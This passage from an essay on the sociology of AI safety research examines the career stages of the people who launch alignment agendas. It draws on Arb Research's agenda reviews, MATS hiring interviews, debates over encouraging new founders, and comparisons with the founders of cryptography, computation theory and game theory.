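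There is less evidence on career age. Most of those respondents were under 30, and few people under 30 have a career age above seven. So more than half of the field is probably early-career, but nobody seems to have measured whether the share is nearer 60% or 90%, and the invented table shows how much that difference matters. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that organisations lacked senior researchers to supervise junior ones, which is consistent with a high early-career share but doesn't measure it. People trying to enter the field are even more junior. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people were expected to complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026, several times the number of technical posts in the 2025 count.

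### Ten agendas outside the case histories

Arb Research's annual review is the nearest thing to a census of agendas. *Methodology*, which explains how the review works, gives a total of about 70 agendas for 2025. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information. They warn that leaving someone out is not strong evidence that the person is unimportant.

The review gives "some names" under each entry, usually of people active at the time, and was not designed as a list of founders. The 2025 entry for debate names Rohin Shah, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Georgios Piliouras and a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, but not Irving, Christiano or Amodei. The reviewers reorganised the 2025 edition around types of solution and made it "less charisma-based", so some agendas closely tied to one person no longer have their own entry. A tally of founders would also count each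 entry once, although the learning-theoretic agenda has three people and iterative alignment has more than 500.

The review can still serve as a rough check on the case histories. The ten agendas below come from the 2025 edition and from *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024). Each has an identifiable originator, and by the 2025 edition four had closed, gone quiet, or no longer had an entry. The sample is not random, and some launch years are approximate.

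| Agenda | Aim | Launch and originator | Career stage | In the reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-like AGI safety | Learn how the brain produces social instincts, and use this in AI | 2022, Steven Byrnes | Between: about ten years after a physics doctorate | Active |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Build a mathematical theory of agents and their alignment | 2018, Vanessa Kosoy | Unknown | Active |
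| Natural abstractions | Find out whether different minds learn the same concepts | 2021, John Wentworth | Unknown | Active |
| Causal abstraction | Test whether a network carries out a given algorithm | 2021, Atticus Geiger | Early-career: doctoral student | Active |
| AI control | Get useful work from AI that may be working against its users | 2023, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris | Early-career: no doctorates, about six years of research at most | Active |
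| Foundations of cooperative AI | Apply game theory to advanced AI systems | 2022, Vincent Conitzer | Established: professor | Active |
| Superalignment | Build an AI system that can do alignment research | 2023, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever | Mixed: career ages of 7 and 10 | Inactive under that name |
| Question-answer counterfactual intervals | Give an AI a formal goal that it works out for itself | 2022, Tamsin Leake | Unknown | No entry in 2025 |
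| Cognitive software | Build AI from limited, understandable steps | 2023, Connor Leahy | Early-career: about three years of research | No public results in 2025 |
| JEPA | Build AI that plans with an abstract model of the world | 2022, Yann LeCun | Established: professor | Inactive at Meta |

Early-career researchers started three of the seven agendas with a known career stage (43%), or four if superalignment counts (57%). Both shares are well below the nine out of eleven (82%) in the case histories. If superalignment counts and all three unknown originators were early-career, the total would be seven out of ten. Even if the sample were random, chance alone would make three out of seven compatible with a true share from about 16% to 75%. Choosing agendas with an identifiable originator may also have favoured well-known professors such as LeCun and Conitzer. The sample doesn't support the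 idea that four in five agendas come from early-career researchers, but it is too small to rule it out.

The four agendas that closed, went quiet or lost their entry show no obvious pattern in their founders' seniority. One came from an early-career founder, one from an established professor and one from a pair at different career stages. The career stage of the fourth agenda's founder is unknown.

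It is often hard to tell whether researchers have abandoned an agenda, because work on the problem may continue after a team or heading disappears. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* listed the name "OpenAI Superalignment Team" as inactive. A reader objected that OpenAI had dissolved the whole team, and one of the reviewers replied that related work seemed to be continuing elsewhere in the company. The same edition listed MIRI's agent foundations team as inactive, but the 2025 edition has an active entry for agent foundations, with researchers such as Abram Demski and Alex Altair. Leake's agenda may have lost its entry only because the reviewers reorganised the list.

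Neither edition includes many proposals that never attracted a second researcher, so readers cannot tell from the reviews how often newcomers' ideas fail. The Alignment Research Center's 2022 contest came closer to a full count, because the center recorded all 197 proposals and gave 56 of them a prize or an honourable mention. If it had also published every entrant's career stage, researchers could have compared the success rates of students and professors directly, at least for one problem.

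## Explanations from inside the field, and a comparison with other fields

People in alignment have suggested several reasons why students and recent graduates launched so many of the field's agendas. One is that organisations mostly hire people to carry out existing research plans, so someone with a new plan has to pursue it as a student or raise money to start an organisation. Another is that established researchers may have more to lose by taking up a strange subject. The founders of cryptography, game theory and two other fields were also mostly young, though few were outsiders to the degree that Eliezer Yudkowsky was in 2001.

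### Whom organisations wanted to hire in 2024

In the winter and spring of 2024, MATS interviewed 31 senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and other prominent people in AI safety to find out which skills the field needed. Each interview lasted between half an hour and two hours. That May, yams, Jones and colleagues (yams is a username) published the results in *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*.

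All the interviewees were anonymous, and the write-up gives a consensus instead of individual opinions, so readers cannot tell how many people held a view. They also cannot tell whether a remark about founders came from a founder or from someone who had refused to fund one.

MATS began by checking the common claim that AI safety most lacked people to lead research. The interviews only partly supported this. The shortage was mainly in medium-sized organisations, and even there the missing skill was often managing people.

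yams and colleagues described three broad types of researcher. "Connectors" link theory with experiments, and choose what to work on from their own picture of the whole problem. "Iterators" run experiments quickly and use each result to decide what to try next. "Amplifiers" know enough to do research themselves but are most useful as managers or communicators.

Their examples of connectors were Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger, Alex Turner and Buck Shlegeris, each of whom has launched or helped launch an agenda. The overlap is partly circular, since starting an agenda is one of the main ways to become known for original ideas. Their examples of iterators include Chris Olah, who launched the circuits agenda. They warned that few people fit a single type and that experienced researchers are especially hard to classify.

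| Where the researcher would work | Most wanted | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety team at a large AI company | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisation with under 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Technical organisation with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

Connectors come up only for independent research, where there is no employer. The interviews suggested that this is because most small organisations exist to pursue one connector's idea, so a second person with a different idea is of little use to them. Christiano's Alignment Research Center fits this description. When MATS asked one interviewee about hiring another person with big ideas, the interviewee said the ideas "would have to be really good".

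In a comment on the results, yams described a typical request as 50 more iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them, and one or two connectors. At that ratio, connectors would get 2% or 3% of the jobs.

Interviewees thought that experienced connectors could change the direction of the field, but that inexperienced ones tended to contribute little. A new iterator can help a team almost immediately by running experiments someone else designed. A new connector has to read widely and test ideas by arguing with experts, who are busy and often work in places closed to outsiders. Connectors are also hard to spot early. Most interviewees who discussed this trusted only long conversations with several experts, usually over weeks, to identify them.

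Funders of independent researchers said they had plenty of talented applicants but wanted more proposals on a few promising existing directions and fewer speculative new agendas. Funders, like employers, were therefore reluctant to support newcomers with original plans.

Academics also wanted iterators most, but they valued connectors more than AI companies or small organisations did, particularly for work that related today's language models to the wider study of AI. This fits the number of founders who were doctoral students, including Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Quintin Pope and Christiano in 2016. But as Transformer reported, safety research is moving to AI companies and nonprofits that have more resources than universities and can act faster. If that continues, fewer people will start out in universities, where new ideas are most welcome.

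The interviews show what existing employers wanted, which isn't the same as what the field needed. One reader compared asking current organisations how many connectors they wanted to asking a company how many chief executives it wanted. Another MATS contributor replied that the team had deliberately said little about the people needed to found new organisations. The interviews also came after almost all the launches in the case histories. Nate Soares and Stuart Russell launched their agendas in 2015 and 2016, when there was hardly any job market in alignment to be shut out of. Some employers also paid for new agendas, as OpenAI did for Olah and Conjecture did for Lee Sharkey. The job market explains where new agendas come from now better than it explains how the early ones began.

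### The second round of interviews

MATS repeated the exercise in the last quarter of 2025, when John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, including a few who worked on policy. MATS Research called the result a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study.

Technical organisations still mainly wanted iterators. In 2024 interviewees' predictions about future needs had shown no consistent pattern, but by late 2025 most of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, because AI would do more of the everyday experimental work. Organisations also expected to need fewer junior people for technical tasks within two to five years.

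Some teams at the leading AI companies said AI had completely changed how they worked in three years. Senior engineers got much more out of it than junior ones, because they could see when a program was badly designed and tell the AI how to fix it. Junior engineers often accepted what the AI wrote, and somebody had to rewrite it later. MATS concluded that training people who can set research agendas might be worth more than training additional people to work on existing ones.

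The two rounds are not strictly comparable. MATS chose the organisations itself both times, and it changed its definition of a connector from someone who linked theory with experiments in 2024 to someone who created an entirely new line of research in 2025. Some of the apparent change in demand could come from this change in definition. When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, a member of MATS replied that nobody there had formally checked, but that employers now seemed to want a mix of connector and iterator, or at least iterators with excellent judgement about what to study.

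The forecast for newcomers is mixed. A student with capable AI agents can test an idea that once required a team, which makes it easier to launch an agenda. But many researchers develop their judgement in junior jobs, and organisations expect to cut those jobs. Organisations already had too few supervisors in 2025, so they looked for people who could work alone. They gave more weight to a recommendation from a colleague they knew than to publications or credentials, which favours time spent in alignment over total years of career experience.

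### Selection at MATS

MATS's admissions show how quickly competition for entry has grown. In summer 2022, when it first took open applications, it accepted 33% of applicants. In summer 2025 it accepted 4.3% of everyone who started an application, or about 7% of those who finished one. Competition among mentors rose too. MATS accepted every prospective mentor in summer 2022 and 27% for its winter 2026 programme.

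Ryan Kidd, the co-executive director of MATS, estimated in the discussion of his post *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that applications from would-be participants were growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of researchers working in the field was growing only 1.25-fold. If both rates held for three years, the number of applicants per working researcher would roughly triple.

Commenters disagreed about what this selection does to original thinkers. One, who hires for Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation that runs LessWrong, thought the typical participant had become weaker and that half of a recent group could not explain why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd disputed this from personal experience, and said that mentors' ratings and scores on programming tests had risen. He accepted that a smaller share of participants now seemed to be strong connectors, but thought their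 number had generally grown because the programme was much larger.

A participant who attended both the fourth and the eighth programmes said the fourth had more very impressive people and also more very incompetent ones. A narrower range of ability would matter for new agendas even if average quality rose. A higher average helps an organisation that needs reliable staff, but a new agenda may depend on one exceptional person who would look like a gamble on an admissions test.

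The programme's incentives also favour safe projects. One mentor at a recent poster session thought most of the work was fairly shallow, partly because participants needed results that would help their careers. For a later group, the mentor chose people who would be happy to spend the whole programme thinking. The mentor had spent a three-month internship that way in 2017, and had produced little at the time except some blog posts.

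MATS reports that about 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work in AI safety and that 10% founded organisations in the field. The 10% figure is high for a training programme, but founding an organisation does not necessarily mean launching a new research agenda. Some of these founders run courses or advise on policy.

### The dispute over founders

Kidd trained as a quantum physicist before he took up AI safety, according to the BlueDot Stories podcast episode *Why AI Safety Needs Founders*. In a November 2025 post he wrote with ChatGPT, he argued that the field drives potential founders away by giving researchers more status, and often more pay, than people who start organisations. He acknowledged that he had a conflict of interest as a founder, and that the post contained many opinions without much evidence.

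His main argument was that a good researcher adds one person's work, while someone who starts a research group or training programme creates places for dozens of others. Another commenter argued that if an organisation's best candidate turns down a job, the second-best usually takes it, but if a founder never starts an organisation, there may be no jobs to fill.

Kidd also answered the objection that the field has too few good ideas to occupy more people. He listed several directions they could work on, and added that a shortage of ideas would be a reason to back more attempts. If each new agenda independently has a 5% chance of success, a funder who backs 20 has a 64% chance of at least one success, even though 19 of the 20 will probably fail.

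This reasoning works well for investors in ordinary companies, who learn from sales which companies have succeeded, but the commenter from Lightcone replied that AI safety has no such market. A founder can raise money, hire staff and publish papers for years without reducing the danger, and others may not notice. Founders therefore need their own understanding of the problem to guide them. The commenter thought the best organisations came from people who developed that understanding by writing a great deal while running their organisations. The commenter still wanted many more people to found organisations, but expected that encouraging young people to do so would mostly produce companies selling training material to the big AI developers.

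Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued that experience matters for founders. He wrote that junior researchers have mentors, but founders must constantly make hard judgements alone and often get no clear sign that they were wrong. He thought most attempts to start interpretability organisations were doomed. He did not object to inexperienced founders with an experienced partner, but struggled to think of an organisation that had gone well without at least one highly experienced co-founder.

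One reader suggested that Apollo Research might be an exception. Kidd pointed to its chief operating officer, Chris Akin, who joined shortly after it began, and another reader replied that Akin's experience did not seem to be in AI safety. No one mentioned Sharkey, who was at Apollo by September 2023, nine months after he co-launched the sparse autoencoder agenda. Whether Apollo is an exception depends on whether a year or so of visible work on the problem counts as being highly experienced.

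Kidd's best example was Nanda himself. When Kidd first invited him to be a mentor, Nanda had published relatively few papers and had little mentoring experience. Kidd now considered him one of the most influential mentors and researchers in the field, and said he would take the same risk again. Kidd thought people learn to found organisations by doing it, but Nanda was starting as a mentor in somebody else's programme, a much smaller responsibility than running an organisation.

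Kidd and his critics disagreed less about research than the title of his post suggests. When pressed, Kidd agreed that strong researchers should found research organisations. He wanted to encourage less experienced people mainly to start other things, such as training programmes, campaigns and products. His critics answered that these need expertise too, because a campaigner has to know what to campaign for.

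Founders in the case histories set up four organisations to pursue an alignment agenda, and these give Nanda's view some support if experience in a neighbouring field counts. Russell and Yoshua Bengio had worked in AI for decades before they set up their organisations, and Daniel Murfet brought mathematical expertise to Timaeus. But only Christiano, at the Alignment Research Center, is known to have had a long record in alignment itself.

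Some commenters worried more that efforts to expand the field would produce the wrong kind of growth. One, who had helped MIRI with recruitment from 2018 to 2020, said the clearest effect they could remember having was on a programmer who became interested in AI safety at a workshop and, a few months later, took a job at OpenAI making its models more capable. Kidd replied that only about 2% of MATS alumni did such work at the leading companies. Another commenter thought that founders are most useful when they work on problems that everybody else neglects, and that the usual advice to join incubators and circulate pitches leads to more organisations of a familiar kind.

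*There should be more AI safety orgs*, an earlier argument on Kidd's side, accepts that it is normally wiser to join an existing organisation, learn from a mentor and help it grow. It argues that the risks from AI and the state of the field make AI safety an exception.

### What funders want from founders

Funders have moved some way towards Kidd's view. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI when it turned to mathematics, now leads AI governance grantmaking at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). He wrote in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, posted as lukeprog (2025), that most of the activities that could make advanced AI go better had no significant project under way, mainly because funders received no promising applications for them. He was hiring recruiters to seek out founders directly. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* is an open call for people to start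 ambitious AI safety projects and compares the field with aviation and medicine, which have long had institutions to investigate accidents and regulate trials.

Muehlhauser's examples included policy advice in neglected countries and better specifications of how AI models should behave, which are gaps the funder had already identified. A funder can lack people to fill such gaps and still have more untested research ideas than it wants, so the new demand for founders does not necessarily contradict what funders told MATS in 2024, that they wanted fewer speculative agendas. This demand may therefore do little to help a student with an original theory of alignment.

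### Four waves

In a discussion on his LessWrong page, Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, divided the people in AI safety into four waves.

| Wave | Arrival | Some of Ngo's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | Before about 2015, setting up the first institutions and ideas | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom, Shane Legg, Wei Dai, Robin Hanson |
| Old guard | Before about 2015, joining or supporting the founders | Paul Christiano, Chris Olah, Andrew Critch |
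| Safety scalers | From about 2015 to 2020, as the field became a profession | Beth Barnes, John Wentworth, Rohin Shah, Ngo himself |
| Newcomers | Since about 2020 | Jesse Hoogland, Leo Gao, Marius Hobbhahn |

Ngo described the lists as "fuzzy intuitions" picked up from gossip and other unreliable sources. The lists record when people arrived, not how old they were. "Founder" means someone who helped create the field, whether or not they launched an agenda.

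He worried that people in the last two waves might not have been capable of founding the field. He still tended to learn the most from people who had been there at the start. He offered several possible reasons. Early blogs had brought unusual thinkers together in a way that would be hard to repeat. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, had later changed what sort of person joined. Perhaps the world now produced fewer people who could start such movements. Or perhaps founders always look brilliant to the people who come after them, because those people work within the founders' way of thinking.

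The last of these would make Ngo's impression misleading. His impression may also be misleading because most people who tried something unusual in 2000 and got nowhere have left no trace in the field, so he was comparing the most successful early arrivals with a much broader group of recent ones.

People from later waves have launched agendas too. Christiano and Olah belong to the second wave. Wentworth, who began the natural abstractions agenda, belongs to the third, and Hoogland, who helped begin developmental interpretability, belongs to the fourth.

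Another participant in the discussion doubted that arriving early was a sign of good judgement. About a dozen people who attended this participant's college between 2017 and 2020 now work full-time in AI safety, far more than from other colleges at the same university. The participant thought they had probably influenced each other, rather than all working out the subject's importance alone. This would also help to explain why many founders were students, since a new idea can spread quickly among people who live together and have not yet chosen careers.

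### Why the task fell to "kids/students"

Wei Dai, whom Ngo had placed in the first wave, replied that Vernor Vinge, a computer science professor and novelist, had set out most of the basic ideas in a 1993 essay on the coming Singularity, yet nobody founded the field until about 2000. Dai asked why the task had fallen to "a bunch of kids/students" rather than to someone with credentials and connections. *Could AI help solve philosophy*, a Forethought page introducing an interview with Dai, describes him as a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and his long-standing contributions to AI safety.

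Vinge was an obvious candidate, but as far as Dai knew, he never joined the early mailing lists or had any contact with people in AI safety.

Ngo was not surprised. He thought that young people and outsiders usually pioneer new fields, because older people are more shaped by established ways of thinking and have more to lose. In his view, these disadvantages outweigh their expertise and resources. He added that the seven years from 1993 to 2000 did not seem like a long delay.

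Bengio's history fits both parts of Ngo's answer. He has blamed his delay on motivated reasoning, and his reputation and research programme were tied to the idea that progress in AI was good.

Turner's case fits less well, because although he had little reputation to protect as a doctoral student, he still felt that he had something to lose. A tenured professor like Russell could take up an odd subject without risking his job. Being wrong may be most damaging for mid-career researchers, who have some reputation but no permanent post, though the case histories include too few of them to test this.

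Dai's own experience suggests another explanation. He began to worry about AI taking over in 1994, when he read one of Vinge's novels in his first year at college. He was as young as Ngo's theory requires and had little to lose, but he went into applied cryptography because he wrongly assumed that plenty of cleverer people would work on the problem. Yudkowsky started an institute partly because he did not make that assumption.

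### The founders of four older fields

Dai thought Ngo's general claim was wrong, because much more established researchers had founded all the fields that came to his mind. He named cryptography, the theory of computation, algorithmic information theory, decision theory and game theory, and cited a chatbot's answer that listed the founders' jobs but not their ages. The table describes the people usually credited with founding four of these fields, at the time of their first major statement.

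| Field | Founder and launch | Age | Career age | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | Claude Shannon, 1949 | 33 | 9 | Researcher, Bell Labs |
| | Ralph Merkle, 1974 | 22 | 0 | Student, Berkeley |
| | Whitfield Diffie, 1976 | 32 | About 11 | Researcher in Hellman's group, Stanford |
| | Martin Hellman, 1976 | 31 | 7 | Faculty member, Stanford |
| Theory of computation | Alonzo Church, 1936 | 32 | 9 | Assistant professor, Princeton |
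| | Alan Turing, 1936 | 24 | About 1 | Fellow of a Cambridge college |
| Algorithmic information theory | Ray Solomonoff, 1960 | 33 | About 9 | Researcher at a small company |
| | Andrey Kolmogorov, 1965 | 61 or 62 | About 40 | Professor, Moscow |
| | Gregory Chaitin, 1966 | About 19 | 0 | Student, New York |
| Game theory | John von Neumann, 1928 | 24 | 2 | Lecturer, Berlin |
| | Oskar Morgenstern, 1944 | 42 | 19 | Economist, Princeton |

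The ages in the table favour Ngo's view. Nine of the eleven were under 35, and their median age was 32, about the same as Bostrom's when he founded his institute at Oxford. Only Kolmogorov and Morgenstern had a career age above fifteen.

Dai has a better case on experience. Five of the eleven (45%) had a career age of seven years or less, compared with 14 of the 18 alignment founders whose stage is known (78%). He is also right that most of the eleven were not outsiders, since eight held posts at leading universities or at Bell Labs, then one of the world's best industrial laboratories. Turing was only 24, but he had already won a college fellowship and the mathematicians around him understood the problem he was solving, whereas Yudkowsky had no degree and no colleagues.

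Several of these dates are debatable. Shannon had set out his theory of secrecy in a classified report in 1945, when he was 29 and five years past his doctorate. Von Neumann proved the central theorem of game theory in 1928, but many economists date the subject from the book he published with Morgenstern in 1944, when he was 40 and a famous professor. Dating it from 1921, when the French mathematician Émile Borel published on games of strategy at age 50, would support Dai's argument more.

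The share of early-career researchers also depends on who is counted. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, who devised the RSA encryption system in 1977, were all within three years of their doctorates. If they count as founders of modern cryptography, the share is eight of fourteen, or 57%.

Algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of something by the length of the shortest program that produces it, is the most evenly divided case. Three people reached its main idea independently, at very different career stages. Chaitin (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, recalled becoming interested in the subject as a teenager, and a reader of the discussion raised his youth as an objection to Dai's list. Kolmogorov was one of the most eminent mathematicians of the century when he published his version. Solomonoff, who reached the idea first, was at a career stage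 between the two.

Cryptography has the clearest example of what Ngo had in mind. In 1974, for a university course project, Merkle proposed a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone could tap. Most experts assumed this was impossible. His instructor did not see the point, so Merkle dropped the course and carried on alone. When he submitted the work to a journal, a reviewer said it was outside the mainstream of cryptography, and it was not published until 1978.

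James Ellis, an older engineer at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, had already described the general principle in an internal report in 1970, when he was 45. The agency kept it secret until 1997, so outsiders who were free to publish got the credit for starting the public field. Something similar could be happening in alignment, where experienced employees of AI companies may have ideas that their employers do not release.

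Dai acknowledged that his examples were narrower and more mathematical than AI safety, at least when they began. This difference may make his puzzle harder to solve. Anyone with the training can check a proof, so Turing did not need a reputation for other logicians to accept his result. A warning that future machines could escape human control has no such proof, so people are more likely to judge it by who gives it. The person who began the first alignment agenda had no credentials, even though one would expect them to matter more in founding AI safety than in founding the theory of computation.

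### Starting a field and starting an agenda

Ngo had hoped to learn from the field's beginnings why nobody had created a new paradigm of AI safety in the past decade, apart from the partial one he credited to Christiano, Olah and a few others. Dai doubted that the field's founding and the lack of new paradigms had the same explanation, since creating a new approach within an existing field may require quite different things from creating the field.

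The case histories support Dai on this point. Only Yudkowsky's first proposal predated the field. He had to persuade people that the problem existed, and there were no senior alignment researchers to do it instead. When Soares co-wrote MIRI's mathematical agenda, he had a salary, colleagues and a list of open problems. Sharkey and his co-authors began with a difficulty that Olah's group had already described. Pope and Turner's shard theory was largely an argument against an existing orthodoxy.

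Game theory went through the same change quickly. In 1950, six years after von Neumann and Morgenstern's book, John Nash, a 21-year-old doctoral student at Princeton, published the idea of equilibrium that now dominates the subject. The established founders had given him a problem, a vocabulary and an audience, and he used them to take the subject in a direction they had not chosen.

Established people can also join a field more easily once it exists. On Ngo's account, Russell and Bengio joined when doing so had fewer downsides for them, because the subject had become respectable. They could equally have joined because the evidence of danger had become stronger. Both changes happened at about the same time, so the dates alone cannot separate the two explanations. Bengio's own account gives more weight to the evidence, since he says that using ChatGPT alarmed him.
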